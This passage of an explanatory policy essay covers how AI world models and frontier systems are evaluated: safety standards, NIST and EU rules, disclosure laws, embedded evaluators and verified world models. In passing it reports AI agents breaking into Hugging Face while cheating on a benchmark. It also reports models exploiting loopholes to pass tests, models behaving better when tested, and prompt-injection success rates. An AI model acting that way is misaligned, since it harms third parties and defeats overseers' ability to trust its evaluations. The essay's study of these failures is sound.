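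Engineers faced the same problem with conventional simulations. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard, V&V 40, covers computer models of medical devices. Its users first write down the question they want to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, called the context of use. They then judge the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. They need stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

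The robot company could follow the same steps. Its software goes through 300 supervised tasks after approval, so the world model is only one part of the decision. If approved software went straight into people's homes, or if the robot carried pans of boiling water, the laboratory should accept a much lower rate of wrong approvals. To show a rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, it would need to test 299 bad versions without wrongly approving any, about five times as many as before.

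Other parts of engineering practice are harder to borrow. Engineers distinguish verification (checking that a program solves its equations correctly) from validation (comparing its results with reality). A learned world model usually has no written equations of motion to check, so nearly all the evidence has to come from validation. Engineers can simulate a bridge under loads nobody has tried because the simulation applies known laws of mechanics. A learned model, however, may be accurate only for situations like those in its training data, so its permitted use should stay close to the test conditions. A new gripper, a new camera or an update to the world model would require repeating at least part of the test.

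Zhang and colleagues describe another problem with using one world model both to train a system and to judge it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car can learn to drive too fast in rain and still score well. The robot company would have this problem if it trained its software in the same world model it uses for approval. In that case, the 60 bad versions should include some trained in that model, because those are most likely to exploit its errors. Using a different model for approval would also help, provided the two do not share errors.

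### What Stanford HAI found and recommended

In a July 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation of world models a "research patchwork" and conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. They note that leading models still make basic physical errors and that high scores can hide weak physical reasoning.

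This is an expert judgement from a short survey, not an experimental result, but gaps in the benchmarks support it. None of the tests of video generators and simulators specifies all three of a use, an acceptable rate of wrong decisions, and enough real trials to check that rate. The authors have ties to the industry, since HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs. A warning that current tests are inadequate does not obviously help companies that sell world models, although a call for public investment in the field might.

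Zhang and colleagues recommend that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, develop shared evaluation methods, and that the agencies responsible for each sector define the operating conditions and what companies must report. Until those methods are ready, existing safety rules should continue to require rigorous field tests. Independent evaluators should also decide the test conditions, since a vendor can choose conditions that suit its product. A public agency that buys an autonomous shuttle, for example, may have to rely on the vendor's own simulator, because only the vendor has the details of the sensors and their known faults. Zhang and colleagues therefore want agencies to be able to inspect such simulators and to pair them with real-world tests.

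The brief also recommends that machines keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, the state they inferred and the action they took. If the household robot broke a glass, an investigator could see whether it had misjudged the glass's position or wrongly predicted what its push would do. Monitoring should continue after release, because even good tests miss rare conditions. The brief says that policy must define how much real-world testing a system needs, but gives no amounts.

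### Who is writing the rules

NIST has concentrated on procedure. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the international network was still citing the draft in its own guidance in July.

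A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. Suppose a system answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80 per cent, but its accuracy on similar questions has a margin of error of about 8 points. According to Executive Gov, NIST notes that the two figures may differ and need separate calculations. Buyers of the robot will use it in kitchens outside the 100 tested, so they need the second figure. NIST tried its method, which also estimates how hard each question is, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

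*NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton researchers, urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. For example, one robot might always fail with the same two kinds of glass, while another fails just as often but unpredictably. A standard that reported only the average would give both the same score, even though an owner can keep the first robot away from those glasses but cannot plan around the second robot's failures.

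NIST is also working on the tests themselves:

- In July 2026 it started a programme that runs models on data kept away from their developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that it begins with models that process images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety.
- In August it released a draft method for building customised tests, the TEVV-Athlon framework. Comments closed on 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
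- In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for risks in chemistry and its first under a partnership with NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports.
- On 24 November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it opened a consultation on measuring uplift, meaning how much a system adds to what its users can do. Comments are open until 22 February.

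The international network began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July guidance as its first best-practice document. The guidance makes a distinction that would help with disputes like the one over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts and settings to find the best a model can do. A laboratory could then publish both kinds of result and label which is which.

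The guidance covers only automatically graded tests of language models. It leaves out most of what the robot test needs, including how to test agents, design new evaluations and interpret results. The network also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, which matters to countries and small laboratories that cannot afford the full versions.

ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee. Their 2022 technical specification 4213 describes how to measure the performance of programs that sort things into categories. It helps testers report results consistently but does not define general intelligence. In 2025 NIST proposed an outline for a broader testing standard, which it intends to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support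 the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses.

The European Commission has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign voluntarily. The international network notes that Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the set-up), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other testers can repeat it). Under Article 51 of the AI Act, benchmarks can help decide whether a model poses systemic risk. But the Act also presumes, without any test of ability, that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

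The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, from June 2025, address which abilities to describe. They rate AI on five levels in nine areas, from language and social interaction to handling objects, and the top level represents full human-level ability. They give governments a common vocabulary, but they are not a set of tasks that a laboratory could run to get a score.

*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal specification with six parts: infrastructure, dataset, task, metrics, constraints and results. The paper is by members of the science working group at MLCommons, an industry and research consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed. Like the robot table, the specification covers the tasks, the budget and the scoring. Separate rules would need to cover who may run the test and what decision the result supports.

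Together, these bodies give guidance on most of the nine matters, but none of it sets a pass mark for general intelligence or for a world model in safety-critical use.

### Criteria from companies

Companies have begun to propose their own criteria for world models. On 3 November 2026 Baidu, which runs driverless taxis, presented a world model for driving called Apollo World together with a set of criteria known as "2+3". TMTPost's *世界模型变天了* (2026) explains the five items:

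| Criterion | Meaning | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Causality (required) | Predicts the next state from the present and the past | On which scenes, and with what accuracy? |
| Interactivity (required) | The world changes when the car acts | How does the tester know the change is correct? |
| Physical accuracy | Skills learned in the model work in reality | How large a drop in performance is acceptable? |
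| Persistence | Objects and details do not drift over time | How much drift, after how many minutes? |
| Real-time operation | Computing time does not grow with the complexity of the scene | On what hardware? |

The criteria are sensible for driving. For example, the interactivity requirement rules out simulators in which other cars follow a recorded path whatever the taxi does, because they cannot show whether a new manoeuvre is safe. But the criteria list abilities without specifying the tasks, the sample, the accepted error or an independent tester. Only Baidu's own data support the claim that Apollo World meets the criteria.

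Some of the figures also measure volume rather than accuracy. TMTPost cites people in the industry who say that Apollo World can drive 100,000 virtual kilometres a day, about as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in three years. A simulator that understated skidding could cover that distance just as fast. Baidu's taxis have driven more than 350 million real kilometres, which gives Baidu excellent material for checking the simulator, but an outsider would still need to see how often the simulator's predictions matched what happened on those roads.

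Other companies have different priorities. Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026) reports on a July forum in Shanghai where representatives of six Chinese companies discussed how to judge world models. Xia Zhongpu chose generalisation, accurate prediction and usefulness for decisions. Wang Hao wanted predictions of what would have happened after a different action, along with memory and speed. Zhu Zheng cared most about a real robot's success rate across many tasks after seeing only a few examples.

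These lists overlap, and all the speakers rejected picture quality as the main measure. But each company could choose the criteria it does best on. Tao Dacheng, who chaired the discussion, remarked that a demonstration measures the best attempt, while deployment measures the worst. None of the lists includes the number of attempts a tester would need to find the bad ones.

### Do early standards fix the wrong measure?

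The main objection to setting standards now is that they may make a poor measure permanent. A standard for world models written a few years ago would probably have rewarded picture quality, because that was what the available benchmarks measured. Once a score affects sales or permits, developers work towards it. Von Laszewski and colleagues warn that hardware vendors may optimise for benchmarks and neglect new problems that the benchmarks miss. The international network sees a similar danger in automatic grading, which can lead testers to favour abilities that are easy to score by machine.

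Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They consider rigid rules premature and expect developers to game or outgrow any threshold set for a whole category, such as renderers. Even NIST asked readers of its 2025 outline to point out content that was not ready for standardisation.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because without a shared standard, buyers have to rely on each vendor's own criteria, and a large company's choice may become the default. Zhang and colleagues, writing about systems that allied countries must be able to use together, argue that shaping standards early is far more effective than reconciling incompatible ones later.

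One way to reduce both risks is to standardise procedure and reporting first and leave the choice of tasks open, which would commit nobody to a particular theory of intelligence. Whatever a benchmark measures, its users need to know the settings, the number of items and the margin of error. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, ranging from a clear definition of the ability being tested to a working contact address. Most of the benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate.

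Besides a set procedure, a standard evaluation needs an outsider to choose the tasks, or at least check that they match the claim. Otherwise, the robot company could test its world model only with plastic cups, document every setting and report a narrow margin of error. The result would be honest but almost useless to someone who owns drinking glasses. Two companies that each designed their own test could also follow the same procedure and produce scores that nobody can compare.

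A standard should specify more where people agree more about the outcome. Everyone agrees that a robot should not drop glasses, so a fixed test with a pass mark is reasonable even if the best way to build a world model is still unknown. The test counts wrong approvals, whatever kind of model produced them. People disagree about what general intelligence is, so a pass mark for it would let a committee decide a question that the evidence has not settled. For general intelligence, it is better to start with rules about procedure and reporting.

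Narrow tests can also become outdated. The robot standard could lapse after three years unless its owners confirmed that the kitchens, faults and limits still matched real use. Reuel and colleagues include retirement as the last stage in a benchmark's life, but none of their 46 criteria covers it, because they could not assess the retirement of benchmarks still in use. A standard could state from the start when it should be retired, for example if three different world models pass with no mistakes while homes still report more drops than the test predicted.

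## What would shared measures let outsiders see?

A company can test its household robot thoroughly and still leave its customers guessing if it keeps the results to itself. The same goes for a laboratory that tests general capability. The case for shared measures is therefore usually also a case for transparency:

1. People outside the laboratories lack comparable knowledge of what AI systems can do.
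2. Common tests would give them that knowledge.
3. Regulators, buyers and the public could then act earlier or better.

If all three claims are true, there is a strong case for developers to run common tests and publish the results.

### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much companies reveal about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies scores out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

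Part of the fall comes from the way the researchers measured it. They changed their criteria and added companies, which Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives as a reason for caution. They also had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

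Wan and colleagues found that companies publish results from many tests but often explain too little about their methods for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A reader who sees that a model scored 85 per cent on a public benchmark therefore cannot tell how much of the score comes from the model having trained on the test material.

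Outsiders can test released models themselves, as ARC Prize and Epoch AI do, but not models that a developer uses only internally. Between August and October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores include those of three models that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not released when METR published its findings in November.

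Unreleased models affect the conclusion about whether the pace of AI progress has changed. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that it had not, apart from a single jump. A perfect common test of every released model would not have settled the question.

A company's public account can differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report, which assesses the dangers of its models, that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The two statements are consistent, but readers of the public one would probably have thought the company was further from the threshold than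 it was.

### What the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish or file evaluation results. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get |
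|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | From companies that signed the code, summaries of safety reports where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | Test results on request; from signatories, a full report on each model with systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Each large developer's safety framework and, with every new frontier model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks | Summaries of the risks from models used internally; serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
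| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours |

None of these rules prescribes a common test. The EU Act comes closest, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But the Act does not specify which ones, and the code leaves the choice largely to each company. The state laws have each company set its own thresholds and explain how it assesses them. Two companies can therefore obey all these rules and publish results that nobody can compare.

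The state laws also cover only catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The laws do not require companies to publish scores for general capability or for world models.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which a rule triggered by release would miss. However, the summaries that companies submit about these models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. Officials may therefore learn about an unreleased model without buyers or independent researchers learning about it.

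### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

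Both companies have since begun:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; may publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; two public reports |
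| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run, and the tools that monitor for it | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

METR's access at Anthropic is the widest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access for other evaluators, and SecureBio is in the lowest.

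OpenAI's programme, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators cannot read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees can often tell an investigator what to look for. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

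Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of the promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. He is right that it has fallen short, since an employee would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Still, the programme improves on tests from outside. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential, and readers can at least find out what Apollo could not check.

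It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind.

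Embedded evaluators can study unreleased models in depth, but their work does not yet make laboratories comparable because each group is investigating something different. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, notes a more basic problem, which is that auditors have no standardised claims to check because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. METR works at both companies and could in principle run one agreed test on the unreleased models of each, which would give results that are both detailed and comparable.

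### What a score leaves hidden

A capability score measures what a system can do, which may be very different from what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues call such a tendency a propensity, and give willingness to take risks as an example. Suppose two household robots each carry a glass safely 99 times in 100 when a tester asks them to be careful, but one of them hurries unless asked to be careful. Both would get the same score on the capability test.

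Common tests can also cover propensities. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that runs 17 benchmarks of how models behave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well without doing the task in 0.8 per cent of attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 per cent. A buyer could not have inferred such a large gap from capability scores. A low rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. Cotra adds that developers may have trained their models to do well on such benchmarks.

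A test also can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as log-perplexity falls, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Shared measures could make this problem slightly worse if every laboratory tested for the same 20 abilities and stopped looking for others. Open-ended investigations such as METR's are a useful safeguard because investigators can follow up on oddities that no benchmark covers.

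Shared tests give outsiders only some of the information they lack. They work well for comparing systems that testers can access, using abilities and tendencies that someone has specified. Outsiders learn little about unreleased systems unless developers agree to include those systems in the tests.

### Open and private tests

If a tester publishes every question, anyone can find the faulty ones, repeat the test and check the marking. But the questions then leak into training data. Private questions stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders have to trust that they are fair and that the tester marked the answers honestly.

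A tester can write 1,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. Outsiders can then examine the public half, which is a fair sample of the secret half because the split was random. If each half is large enough, comparing scores on the two can also reveal leaks, as with FrontierMath's exposed and held-out problems. If a model scores 80 per cent on the public half and 70 per cent on the secret half, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is about 5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 questions in each half, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance.

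A tester can also prove that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. Before the test, the tester runs the secret questions through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single letter changes. The tester publishes only the code. After retiring the questions, the tester publishes them too, and anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. This check doesn't show whether the questions were good.

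Private questions can also leak during testing, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record them. ARC Prize calls the games it uses for commercial models semi-private for this reason. Running the test on a computer that neither side controls would avoid the problem, since the developer would not see the questions and the tester could not copy the model. But the developer would have to let the model, its most valuable property, leave its own servers. Embedded evaluators could instead bring private questions into the laboratory, provided they controlled the machine that stored them.

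These remedies reduce the trust that outsiders need, but somebody independent still has to check the secret questions.

### Would anyone act on the results?

Knowledge leads to better decisions only if someone has the power and a reason to use it, as buyers do. A company that wants an AI agent to read its email can look up how often hidden instructions in a message take over a model. In Gray Swan's tests, 15 such attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent of the time. These figures are so far apart that the comparison is useful even if neither is exact.

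Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* offers some indirect evidence that customers can influence disclosure. In the index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models, such as data and computing power. This may be because business customers ask for the information, or because the companies with less to hide happen to sell to businesses.

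Governments are large customers too. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the political scientist Amy Zegart, who wrote the Stanford brief with Zhang and others, proposes that US agencies require the brief's recommended safeguards in every purchase of autonomous systems and simulators. This could work faster than a new law, because an agency can refuse to buy. It would not affect companies that sell only to private customers.

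Regulators have less basis for acting. A developer does not break any of the laws in the table just by scoring poorly. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required report or for not following its safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but it would first have to decide that the risk justified doing so, and there is no agreed threshold score for that decision.

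People with the same evidence can also disagree about what to do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Access narrowed this disagreement but did not end it, because the threshold was not a number on an agreed test. A shared measure is most likely to lead to earlier action if its users decide beforehand what they will do at a given score. Otherwise, they may only argue about what the score means.

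### The costs of disclosure

Rivals can also read what a company publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about.

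The argument is strong for methods but weaker for scores. A rival that learns which training technique doubled a company's progress can copy it, but if it learns only that progress doubled, it knows there is something to find and still has to work out what. OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Common scores are among the less damaging things a laboratory could disclose. Explaining why the scores rose is more damaging, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement about this more than is ideal.

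A published score, like a standard, also gives developers a reason to work towards it and neglect other abilities. METR's estimate may overstate Anthropic's progress because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train on. Testers can limit this by changing the tasks regularly and occasionally running a different, unannounced test of the same ability. If a model's score rises by 12 points on the familiar test and by 4 on the new one, most of the gain is probably specific to the familiar tasks.

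The least visible harm from a shared test is false reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has some dangerous ability, and a common test detects it 70 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test is useful, because the share of models with the ability falls from 10 per cent to 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3.2 per cent, among those that pass. But suppose also that a model with the ability has a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm with safeguards and a 25 per cent chance when they are relaxed, and that companies relax them for every model that passes. The risk is then 0.5 per cent for an untested model with safeguards (10 per cent of 5 per cent), but 0.8 per cent for a model that has passed (3.2 per cent of 25 per cent). People are less safe because they trusted the test too much. Publishing the share of dangerous models that a test misses, where it can be estimated, would help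 to prevent this.

### Explicit world models as something to inspect

Some researchers want developers to build systems that are easier to inspect. An explicit world model, unlike a language model's internal one, is a separate component with its assumptions about the world written out, ideally in equations or statements that an expert can read.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives such a model a central role in a three-part framework. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system will meet the specification, or at least calculates a bound on the probability that it will fail to.

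Suppose a robot carries a glass on a tray. The glass starts to slide when the tangent of the tray's angle exceeds the friction coefficient μ, which measures how well the glass grips the tray. If the world model assumes that μ is at least 0.2, the glass stays put up to about 11 degrees. The specification forbids sliding, and the verifier proves that the control program never tilts the tray by more than 10 degrees. But on a wet tray μ may be only 0.1, and the glass then slides at about 6 degrees, so it can slide and fall even though the proof is correct.

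An inspector who read the line "μ is at least 0.2" could have asked about wet trays before anyone broke a glass. In a learned video simulator, the same mistake would be spread across billions of numbers, and a tester would find it only by trying a wet tray. How much a world model helps an inspector therefore depends on how readable it is. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly rank a trained black-box simulator near the bottom of their scale, a causal model that human experts have fully audited higher, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics higher still.

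Yoshua Bengio's later proposal, Scientist AI, keeps several theories at once to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system with no goals of its own. It has two parts: a world model that generates theories that could explain the data, and a second part that answers questions by weighting those theories by their probability. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

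Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the tray is dry, in which case a 10-degree tilt breaks the glass once in 1,000 attempts, and 0.1 to the theory that the tray is wet, in which case it breaks one time in five. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2.1 per cent, which is just above the robot company's limit of 2 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the tilt. An inspector could see that the refusal depends almost entirely on the wet-tray theory, and check whether 0.1 is a sensible probability for it. This works only if the theories mean what their wording suggests and the system weighs them correctly. Bengio and colleagues would use neural networks for much of this work, so part of the system would still be hard to inspect.

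The main objection is that nobody may be able to model the real world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements far more detailed than any that exist. The objection is hardest to answer for the dangers that worry people most. Proving that a system will never help cause an epidemic or manipulate a voter would seem to require a reliable model of human bodies or minds.

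Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If the proof limits the chance of harm to ε when the world model is right, and the model is wrong in some important way with probability q, then all that anyone can guarantee is

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q) · ε + q

If ε is one in a million and q is 1 per cent, the limit is just over 1 per cent. A better proof would barely change it, so nearly all the remaining effort should go into checking the model.

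Defenders can reply that a world model does not have to be complete or exact. The robot's model could allow μ to be anything above 0.05, which is easier to justify than 0.2. The robot would then have to keep the tray within about 3 degrees of level, which would make it slower but safer. Cautious ranges work well when someone knows the plausible values, as engineers do for friction, but much less well for predicting how a person will respond to an argument. Explicit world models are therefore most promising for narrow physical tasks. Even for those, an inspector would need trials in real kitchens to check whether the ranges are wide enough.
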